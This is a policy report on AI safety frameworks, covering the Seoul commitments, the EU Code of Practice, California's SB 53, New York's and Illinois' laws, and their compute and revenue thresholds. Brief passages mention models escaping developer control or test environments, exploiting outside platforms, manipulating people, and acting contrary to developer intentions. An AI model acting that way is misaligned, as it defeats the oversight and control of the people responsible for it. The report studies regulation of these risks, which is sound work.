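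Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung tests its models for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and has a team attack them to look for security flaws. If the testers find a problem, the developers can retrain the model or choose a safer one. This process is sensible for such devices, but the framework has no thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

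Samsung's *AI Ethics* page says the company joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" in May 2024 and fulfilled it in February 2025, partly by announcing its framework. That pledge is separate from the Seoul commitments, which Samsung also signed. Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* reports that companies signed the pledge on 22 May 2024, the day after the commitments, and that it covers cooperation with safety institutes and ways to identify AI-generated content. The timing of the framework suggests that Samsung was responding to the commitments and confused the names, but the framework's content is closer to the pledge.

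IBM signed both too, and has since described pledges of this kind, including the business pledge, as voluntary and non-binding.

### Whether a company behind the frontier needs a framework

Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung could argue that a framework is pointless for a company with no frontier models. The Seoul text partly supports this. Its commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the UK government's publication of the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company without such a model can't break the promises about testing and thresholds.

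The promise to publish is harder to get out of, because the companies made it by name and with a deadline. The UK government's text also lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Inflection could have complied with a short public statement that it had stopped training frontier models and would publish a framework before it started again. White said in the interview that the company had stopped, but not that it would publish a framework before resuming.

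The definition of frontier AI has a weakness, because it compares a model with its rivals instead of measuring the harm it could do. In 2026, a company a year behind the leaders might reach the biology capabilities that made them add safeguards in 2025. Its model would not count as frontier AI, because the leaders would by then have more capable models, but it could be just as dangerous as their 2025 models.

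The company might argue that its model adds little danger when better ones are already available. That argument is reasonable if the better models are equally easy to misuse, but much weaker if they have filters and the company's own model weights are free to download, as Falcon's and many of Granite's are.

A modest framework with a simple trigger like Magic's would also take these companies little effort. Nvidia published one even though it says it is not developing any frontier models.

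If Inflection really has stopped training large models, the reply is a good reason for it not to write a full framework. It is also a good reason for IBM and Samsung to keep theirs short, with a trigger for more testing if their models become much more capable. The reply is weaker for the Technology Innovation Institute because it releases general-purpose weights, and it fails for Mistral because Mistral kept building large general-purpose models.

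### What missing the date cost

The Seoul commitments had no penalty, so companies that broke them mainly risked bad publicity. The Midas Project named Mistral, Meta and xAI in its press release, and urged governments not to let companies benefit from the reputation a safety promise brings while failing to keep it. But Meta had published on time. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), which reported on the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, also named Meta in its headline, alongside xAI. A company reading the coverage could have concluded that publishing did little to protect it from bad publicity.

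Lacking a framework lowered a company's score in the rankings only slightly. The institute averages six category grades, so each counts for a sixth. If Mistral had published a framework as weak as xAI's, which got a D (1.0), its overall score would have risen by up to about 0.17, from 0.33 to 0.50. It would still have had an F, but it would have ranked ahead of DeepSeek, which had 0.47 and no framework at the time.

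The institute also gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing safety commitments. Mistral therefore scored slightly higher than it would have if it had never signed the Seoul commitments, even though it did not keep its promise to publish a framework.

The grades seem to have put the least pressure on the companies that scored lowest. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. Five of the nine companies completed it, but the three with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not respond, although xAI had responded to every earlier edition.

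There is no firm evidence that any signatory lost a contract or an investor for missing the deadline. In July 2025, when xAI still had only its draft, the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as those given to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September 2025, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a funding round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

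No regulator acted on a missed Seoul deadline. The European and Californian rules that followed apply to companies based on the models they build and sell, whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments.

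## Frameworks required by law, July 2025 to December 2026

The European Union was the first to require frameworks from some developers, in August 2025. California followed in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that aren't yet in force. In all four places, each company still writes its own framework. The rules differ mainly in who can read it and what a company risks by ignoring it.

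### What the EU Code requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply, and the duties took effect on 2 August. Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means.

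The text of the Code's safety chapter appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its first commitment is to write a framework, which must contain:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run quick tests, with reasons for choosing them
- tiers of risk, the criteria for accepting a risk, and the safeguards that each tier requires
- an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far
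- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and how
- who is responsible for which risks, and how the company will update the framework

The estimate does not match any of METR's nine common parts. It gives the regulator advance notice, because a company that expects to pass its highest tier within six months must say so in writing.

A company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a covered model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. If it notified the Commission on 1 September 2026 and planned a release on 1 October, the framework would be due on 17 September, two weeks before release, because that is earlier than the four-week deadline of 29 September. The company would then have five business days, until 24 September, to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of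 the Commission that supervises these models.

The public may see much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks only when this is needed to reduce risk, and some models that are no more dangerous than existing ones are exempt. A company can therefore comply fully with the Code without ever publishing even a summary of its framework.

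For the first year the Commission could not enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models, order recalls, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, including xAI's Grok 4, which came out a few weeks before the cut-off. Enforcement did not change what a framework must contain or require developers to publish it.

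### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Many of these companies are small or specialized and unlikely to have a model that the safety chapter covers.

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories accepted the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. All but IBM and Mistral had already published a framework, if xAI's draft counts. IBM's models are small, so Mistral was the only one of the nine that the Code might have prompted to publish its first framework. Mistral still has no known public framework.

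xAI announced that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it rejected the rest of the Code. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the EU of "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the list.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path with AI. The AI Act still applies to Meta. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that hasn't signed the Code must show compliance in some other way and may still sign at any time.

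Meta had published its own framework five months before it rejected the Code, but that framework left it much more freedom than the Code would have. Meta had promised to protect its most dangerous models only as far as was "commercially practicable", while the Code would have required it to justify its risk tiers and give a regulator the full text. Mistral did the reverse, signing the Code without publishing a framework. A signature on the Code is therefore a poor guide to whether outsiders can read a company's framework.

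### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires a safety framework from companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have yearly revenues above $500 million.

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

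A company's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Five of them match parts that METR considers common to frameworks: thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, internal governance and updates. The others include outside assessment, serious incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The list omits METR's remaining four parts, so the company doesn't have to state when it would halt deployment, when it would halt development, how often it will test, or whether its testers will try to draw out everything a model can do. It must consider its test results when deciding whether to release a model, but the law doesn't specify which results should stop a release.

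An earlier draft of SB 53 required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an outside auditor every year (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The legislature dropped both requirements.

Even so, the law added several duties that the Seoul commitments lacked:

- The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
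- With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

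Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, applies the penalty to companies that fail to publish a framework or fail to follow the one they have published. The second ground matters more for early publishers like OpenAI, because it makes their existing promises enforceable. The maximum is small, though, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is at least fifteen times higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $3 billion, while California's would still be $1 million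 per violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California finished its own law. The original bill was much harsher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment brought the act close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

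The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* covers the same ten subjects as California's law, but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which could require companies to send their frameworks directly to the office.

Illinois legislators passed their version by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making it the first state law to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

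| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
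| Can sue for these penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see the unredacted documents. They must have no financial interest in the company, and their pay can't depend on their findings. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build enough auditing expertise.

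The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. If a company promised only to "consider" delaying a dangerous model, the auditor might accept minutes of a meeting at which executives considered a delay.

New York and Illinois will also require large frontier developers to register from January 2027. A company that doesn't file a disclosure statement faces a further penalty of $1,000 a day, and both states will publish the names of those that have filed. These would be the first official lists of large frontier developers, though they depend on companies filing.

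*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set. Their wording supports this, since New York and Illinois use California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. A company can therefore probably write one framework for all three.

### What companies published around the deadlines

Developers published first frameworks in the run-up to the Paris summit, but most of what they published around August 2025 and January 2026 were new versions of older documents. This suggests that the laws did not create many new publishers.

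| Date | Company | Document | First framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Second main version of its Preparedness Framework | No |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.2 of its policy | No |
| August 2025 | Nvidia | Version marked as applicable from that month | No |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Finished framework | Only if the draft doesn't count |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Third version | No |
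| December 2025 | Anthropic | Separate compliance framework for California | No, additional |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Replacement for the August text | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0 of its policy | No |
| 2026 | Microsoft | Revised framework | No |
| April and May 2026 | Anthropic | Versions 3.1 to 3.3 | No |

California's deadline clearly prompted two of these, xAI's December text and Anthropic's compliance framework.

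The link with the EU's date is weaker. xAI finished its framework 18 days after the European duties began and three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter. But it had promised the framework for May, so it may just have been late. Nvidia never signed the Code.

Anthropic's policy has changed more often since the California law took effect. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions from September 2023 to the end of 2025 and five since then. Frequent revision may mean a company is keeping its framework up to date, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know which promise was in force when a model came out.

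### Rewrites that removed promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. It also drops the implied promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if it did so, less careful rivals would set the pace of AI development.

This is a serious argument if the pause would be long and no other company would join it. It is weaker for a short pause to fix a specific safeguard, which might cost a company a few months' sales without changing who leads the field. A promise to pause also gives staff and regulators something definite to cite when a launch date is close. Even a rule that a company would probably break can make the decision harder for its executives, which supports Williams and Freund's objection to the change.

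OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025. Its revised framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. The revision also stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its product usage rules.

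Google had already made its safeguards partly dependent on other companies in February 2025. The September version of its framework was stronger in one respect, adding a threshold for models that manipulate people. Reviewers have still counted Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the developers that weakened their commitments as their models improved.

Together, these exceptions give the least careful developer a large influence on all the others. A legal minimum for safeguards would solve this because it would apply to every covered company at once, but current American laws don't set one.

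These laws may encourage weaker promises. A company can face a penalty for releasing a model that scores 52% if its framework says "we will not release a model that scores above 50%", but it has very little to violate if the framework only says "we may delay release". There is no proof that any company rewrote its framework for this reason. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it attributed the change to competition and uses a different document to comply with the law.

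A court might have to decide whether Anthropic can be penalized for breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, which suggests that it would not expect a penalty. But California's SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as written protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the policy arguably fits that definition. The law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

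### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Midas argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

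The dispute was over how to interpret a single passage in a document that OpenAI itself had written. If a court accepted a company's reading whenever the text was unclear, companies would benefit from drafting unclearly. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not a company's failure to follow its framework.

As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have been penalized under SB 53, or by the European Commission for lacking a framework. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. In California, the Attorney General has to learn of a breach before suing, and much of the evidence is confidential, since incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce yearly anonymized reports on incidents until January 2027,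 so outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported.

Regulators also still have to decide what counts as compliance. *Trust but Verify* lists choices California has yet to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. A vague framework is hard to challenge until someone decides how much detail the law requires.

### California's proposals and the federal response

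OpenAI called for a stronger law in August 2026. On 18 November, California published recommendations that would end much of the companies' freedom to set their own rules. Under these recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

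Newsom's office justified the plan by citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The plan consists of recommendations, so no company has to follow it yet. But Newsom had already signed two laws that would help with outside testing. Senate Bill 813 sets up a system of independent organizations that can assess models, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

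The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the US Senate removed it from a budget bill. In December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal broadband money to states' AI policies. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 remained in force. Congress could override it with a federal law.

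Some pre-emption proposals would spare "generally applicable" state laws, those that don't single out AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concludes that SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it creates duties specifically for AI companies. The same reasoning applies to the New York and Illinois laws.

The main practical argument for pre-emption is that a developer can't train a different model for every state. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that a second frontier training run could cost a billion dollars, so one state's demands would affect the model that everyone else uses. This is a strong objection to rules about how companies train their models, but it hardly applies to a duty to publish a framework, because a company can publish the same document for all fifty states. It applies more to California's new proposals, especially state-set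 standards during training, because they move from requiring publication towards controlling development.

The existing state laws allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California can accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. Illinois goes further and requires any federal substitute to include independent audits.

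State legislators have converged on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, partly because this is less contentious than legal liability. The Carnegie Endowment traces the approach to the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, after which state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that agreement is emerging on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition, and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

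### New publishers or existing ones

So far the laws have mainly bound companies that had already published frameworks. METR listed the same twelve companies in March and December 2025, even though the EU's duties began and California passed its law in between. The only possible exception is xAI, if its draft doesn't count as a published framework. DeepSeek, the clearest newcomer since December, signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU Code.

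California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. They wanted the law to make existing publishers report more reliably. The EU's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety chapter. A law can speed up publication only among the developers it covers, and California's probably covers few of the eight signatories that had no framework in December 2025.

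The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 fits the Paris deadline much better than the early stages of California's SB 53. Still, the laws might have had an effect before they took force. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, four weeks before Meta published its framework, and companies already knew that European duties were coming. Some may have wanted a framework in place before the law required one.

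The laws probably matter more for keeping existing frameworks in place than for creating new ones. Naver, whose models are probably too small to be covered by California's SB 53, was free to drop severe risks from its framework in July 2026. A company covered by SB 53 can weaken its promises if it publishes the change and a justification, but it can't legally abandon its framework.

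## Developers that the legal thresholds leave out

Each law applies only to developers that pass all of its coverage thresholds, so a company can train one of the world's largest AI models, or be one of the world's richest businesses, and still have no legal duty to write a framework.

### The tests as enacted

| | Training compute | Company size | Link to the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No test | Developer places the model on the EU market |
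| California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yearly revenue above $500 million | None stated |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
| Illinois | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yearly revenue above $500 million | None stated for the framework duty |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced models. The developer has to supply the evidence, and can't argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those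 of the most advanced models.

The American laws set fixed numerical thresholds. California's is 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). New York first planned to define a large developer by its spending on compute, but the final amendment adopted California's revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The enacted Illinois law closely follows both states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

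The state laws also create a middle group of developers, which pass the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but have revenue of $500 million or less. They don't need a framework, but they must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies its civil penalty only to developers above the revenue threshold, and the New York and Illinois laws do the same, so the middle group faces no civil penalty under these laws for ignoring its duties.

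### What counts towards the thresholds

All three state laws add the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then used another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model would be covered.

A start-up that fine-tunes another developer's large open-weight model with little compute seems to fall outside the California and New York laws, which define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under an explicit EU rule, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

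Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The European Commission leaves out the compute that went into training the teacher. It does count the compute spent on generating the training text, unless that text is publicly available. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters:

- Writing the text takes about 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
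- Training the student takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total is 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the student model falls below the EU threshold even if training its teacher took ten times as much compute. The state laws don't mention distillation. An earlier version of New York's act covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, probably in response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but legislators dropped the provision. CSIS points out that naming one technique would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

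A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A minority investor without control doesn't count, so a start-up would stay exempt if a company with $100 billion in revenue bought 10% of it. If that company bought the whole start-up, the company's revenue from the previous year would count immediately.

### Eight developers and the thresholds

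California's test for 2026 uses revenue from 2025. The compute figures below come from estimates or from the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens. "Uncertain" means there is too little public information to determine the result.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue in 2025, with affiliates | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ | Billions of dollars | Covered | Covered |
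| xAI | Grok 4 above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million, including the social network X | Covered | Covered |
| Mistral | Not disclosed | Probably below $500 million | Uncertain | Probably not |
| DeepSeek | V3 about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Uncertain | Not for V3, uncertain for later models | Not for V3 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not disclosed | None known | Not without a release | No |
| Thinking Machines | Not disclosed | Far below $500 million | Uncertain | No |
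| Reflection AI | Not disclosed | Far below $500 million | Uncertain | No |
| Apple | Not disclosed for its server model | Over $400 billion | Uncertain | Probably not |

Mistral is the European developer closest to the thresholds. Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion parameters for each token, so its training would pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 41 trillion tokens. The longest training run among the example models in the Commission's guidelines used 36 trillion tokens, so Large 3 might be slightly below the threshold. However, private synthetic data and reinforcement learning would also count and could push it above. The older Mistral Large 2 is more likely to have passed the threshold, but Mistral has until August 2027 to comply for that model. Large 3 would need about 407 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, which is implausible.

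DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion parameters for each one, so its training compute was about a third of the EU threshold. Its later models need separate estimates. DeepSeek's revenue under California's test is uncertain because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose income would count under the affiliate rule. DeepSeek might therefore exceed California's revenue threshold even if it earned little from AI.

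Apple, unlike the start-ups, has ample revenue but modest models. The model that runs on its phones has about 3 billion parameters and could not plausibly pass either threshold. Apple hasn't disclosed the size of its server model, and in January 2026 it said its next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Fine-tuning a Gemini model probably wouldn't make Apple a frontier developer under California law. In the EU, a company that commissions a model and releases it under its own name can be the responsible provider, so Apple's status there depends on the details of its agreement with Google.

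The three start-ups are exempt in California because their revenue is too low, however large their models are. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, and the company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched publicly in February 2025, just after the Paris summit, and raised about $2 billion that July. Reflection AI, which plans to release open-weight frontier models, raised about $2 billion in October 2025. None of the three signed the Seoul commitments, although Safe Superintelligence could have joined when the UK government added four companies in February 2025.

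These sums are enough to pay for training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines assume that an Nvidia H100 chip can do up to 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that rate in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 56 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the training run costs about $112 million. With 20,000 chips, it would take about four months. Experiments and staff would add a lot to the cost, but a laboratory with $2 billion could still afford it.

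Outsiders have trouble checking even which developers the thresholds cover. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concluded that California's law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably too few, because Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for California, and developers often don't disclose their compute.

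### Foreign developers with no local office

EU law applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). A developer who uploads weights to a public repository that Europeans can use is placing the model on the market, even if the download is free, as long as the upload is part of a commercial activity. The developer is responsible, not the website that hosts the files.

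A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before releasing the model. Open-source developers are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. If Reflection AI released worldwide the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it would therefore have duties under EU law while remaining exempt from US state laws.

A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company built the model into a product and sold it there, the Commission would treat that company as the model's provider.

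New York's law also reaches foreign developers. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a New York bank downloaded a Chinese developer's model and ran it on its own computers, the model would be operating in the state. The law would then require a framework from the Chinese developer, if it met the compute and revenue tests, but not from the bank, because the bank didn't train the model.

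California's law has no clause about territory, but its definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for copying or modification, which fits a public download. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly requires any large developer to register if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state.

Enforcement would be harder. The US Constitution lets a state's courts hear a case against an outside company only if the company has sufficient ties to the state. Selling a paid service to Californians would be much better evidence of such ties than posting files on a public website. Even if the state won, it would have to collect the penalty from a company that might own nothing in the United States. The EU can at least threaten larger fines and restrict a model's sale.

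### The case for leaving developers out

California's legislators wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A framework commits a company to tests, security measures and legal review, which are a greater burden for a company with 20 employees than for Google. If the smaller company's models are also much less capable than those already on sale, they probably add little risk.

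Compute and revenue are also practical tests, because a developer can estimate its training compute before it starts training and already knows last year's revenue. The European Commission considers compute the most suitable criterion for now, partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might really have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵.

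In Europe, the main complaint has been that the threshold covers too many developers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The category is less useful when so many models are presumed to be among the world's most advanced. The Commission planned a review for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but there is no firm evidence that it had changed the threshold by early December.

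### Efficient models and companies without revenue

A fixed compute threshold covers less as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. After three years, a developer could build a model with that ability while staying below both the EU presumption and the American thresholds.

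Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

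The revenue test is harder to defend on grounds of risk, because the danger depends on what a company's models can do and how well it controls them, not on whether it has customers. The test also favours developers that give their models away. Reflection AI, for example, could release the world's most capable open-weight model for free and remain exempt for years because its revenue was too low.

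Safe Superintelligence's founders said that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. If it kept to that plan, it would not have to produce even the short report that California requires from smaller frontier developers when they release a model. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must assess and report risks from internal use. The company could therefore run a very powerful model internally and tell the state nothing unless a critical safety incident occurred.

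Cost is not a good reason to exempt a company with billions of dollars in funding. It is also a weaker reason than it seems for exempting very small companies, since Magic wrote a framework when it had 23 employees. Concern for small developers justifies asking less of them at first, but not exempting them regardless of what their models can do.

### Other possible triggers

Laws could instead base coverage on what a model can do. The EU's power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP is a version of this, and the Commission can also add benchmarks to its criteria. But capability is harder to know in advance, because a developer would have to test its model before knowing whether the law required testing. The EU also judges capability relative to the most advanced models, a weakness it shares with the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

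Spending is easier to measure. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the state earlier defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. That test could have covered a well-funded start-up with no customers, but New York dropped it when it copied California. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would cover a model costing more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million developing models in the previous 12 months. The condition on the developer's spending matters because the cost of a final training run excludes the experiments that made the run cheap.

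A law could also define coverage by the company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, suggesting research spending as one way to identify which companies to cover. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for a transparency law gave, as examples, thresholds of about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. Covering companies that meet either threshold would improve on California's test, because a company could no longer avoid coverage just by having no revenue. The spending threshold might still leave out a laboratory that expected to make $2 billion last three years.

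A spending test would be hard to apply because private companies don't usually publish their research budgets, and it could miss a small team that distils a dangerous model cheaply. It would be better to require full frameworks from developers who spend above a threshold, and a few inexpensive benchmarks from everyone else who trains general-purpose models. A high score would trigger more testing, as in METR's template for developers behind the frontier.

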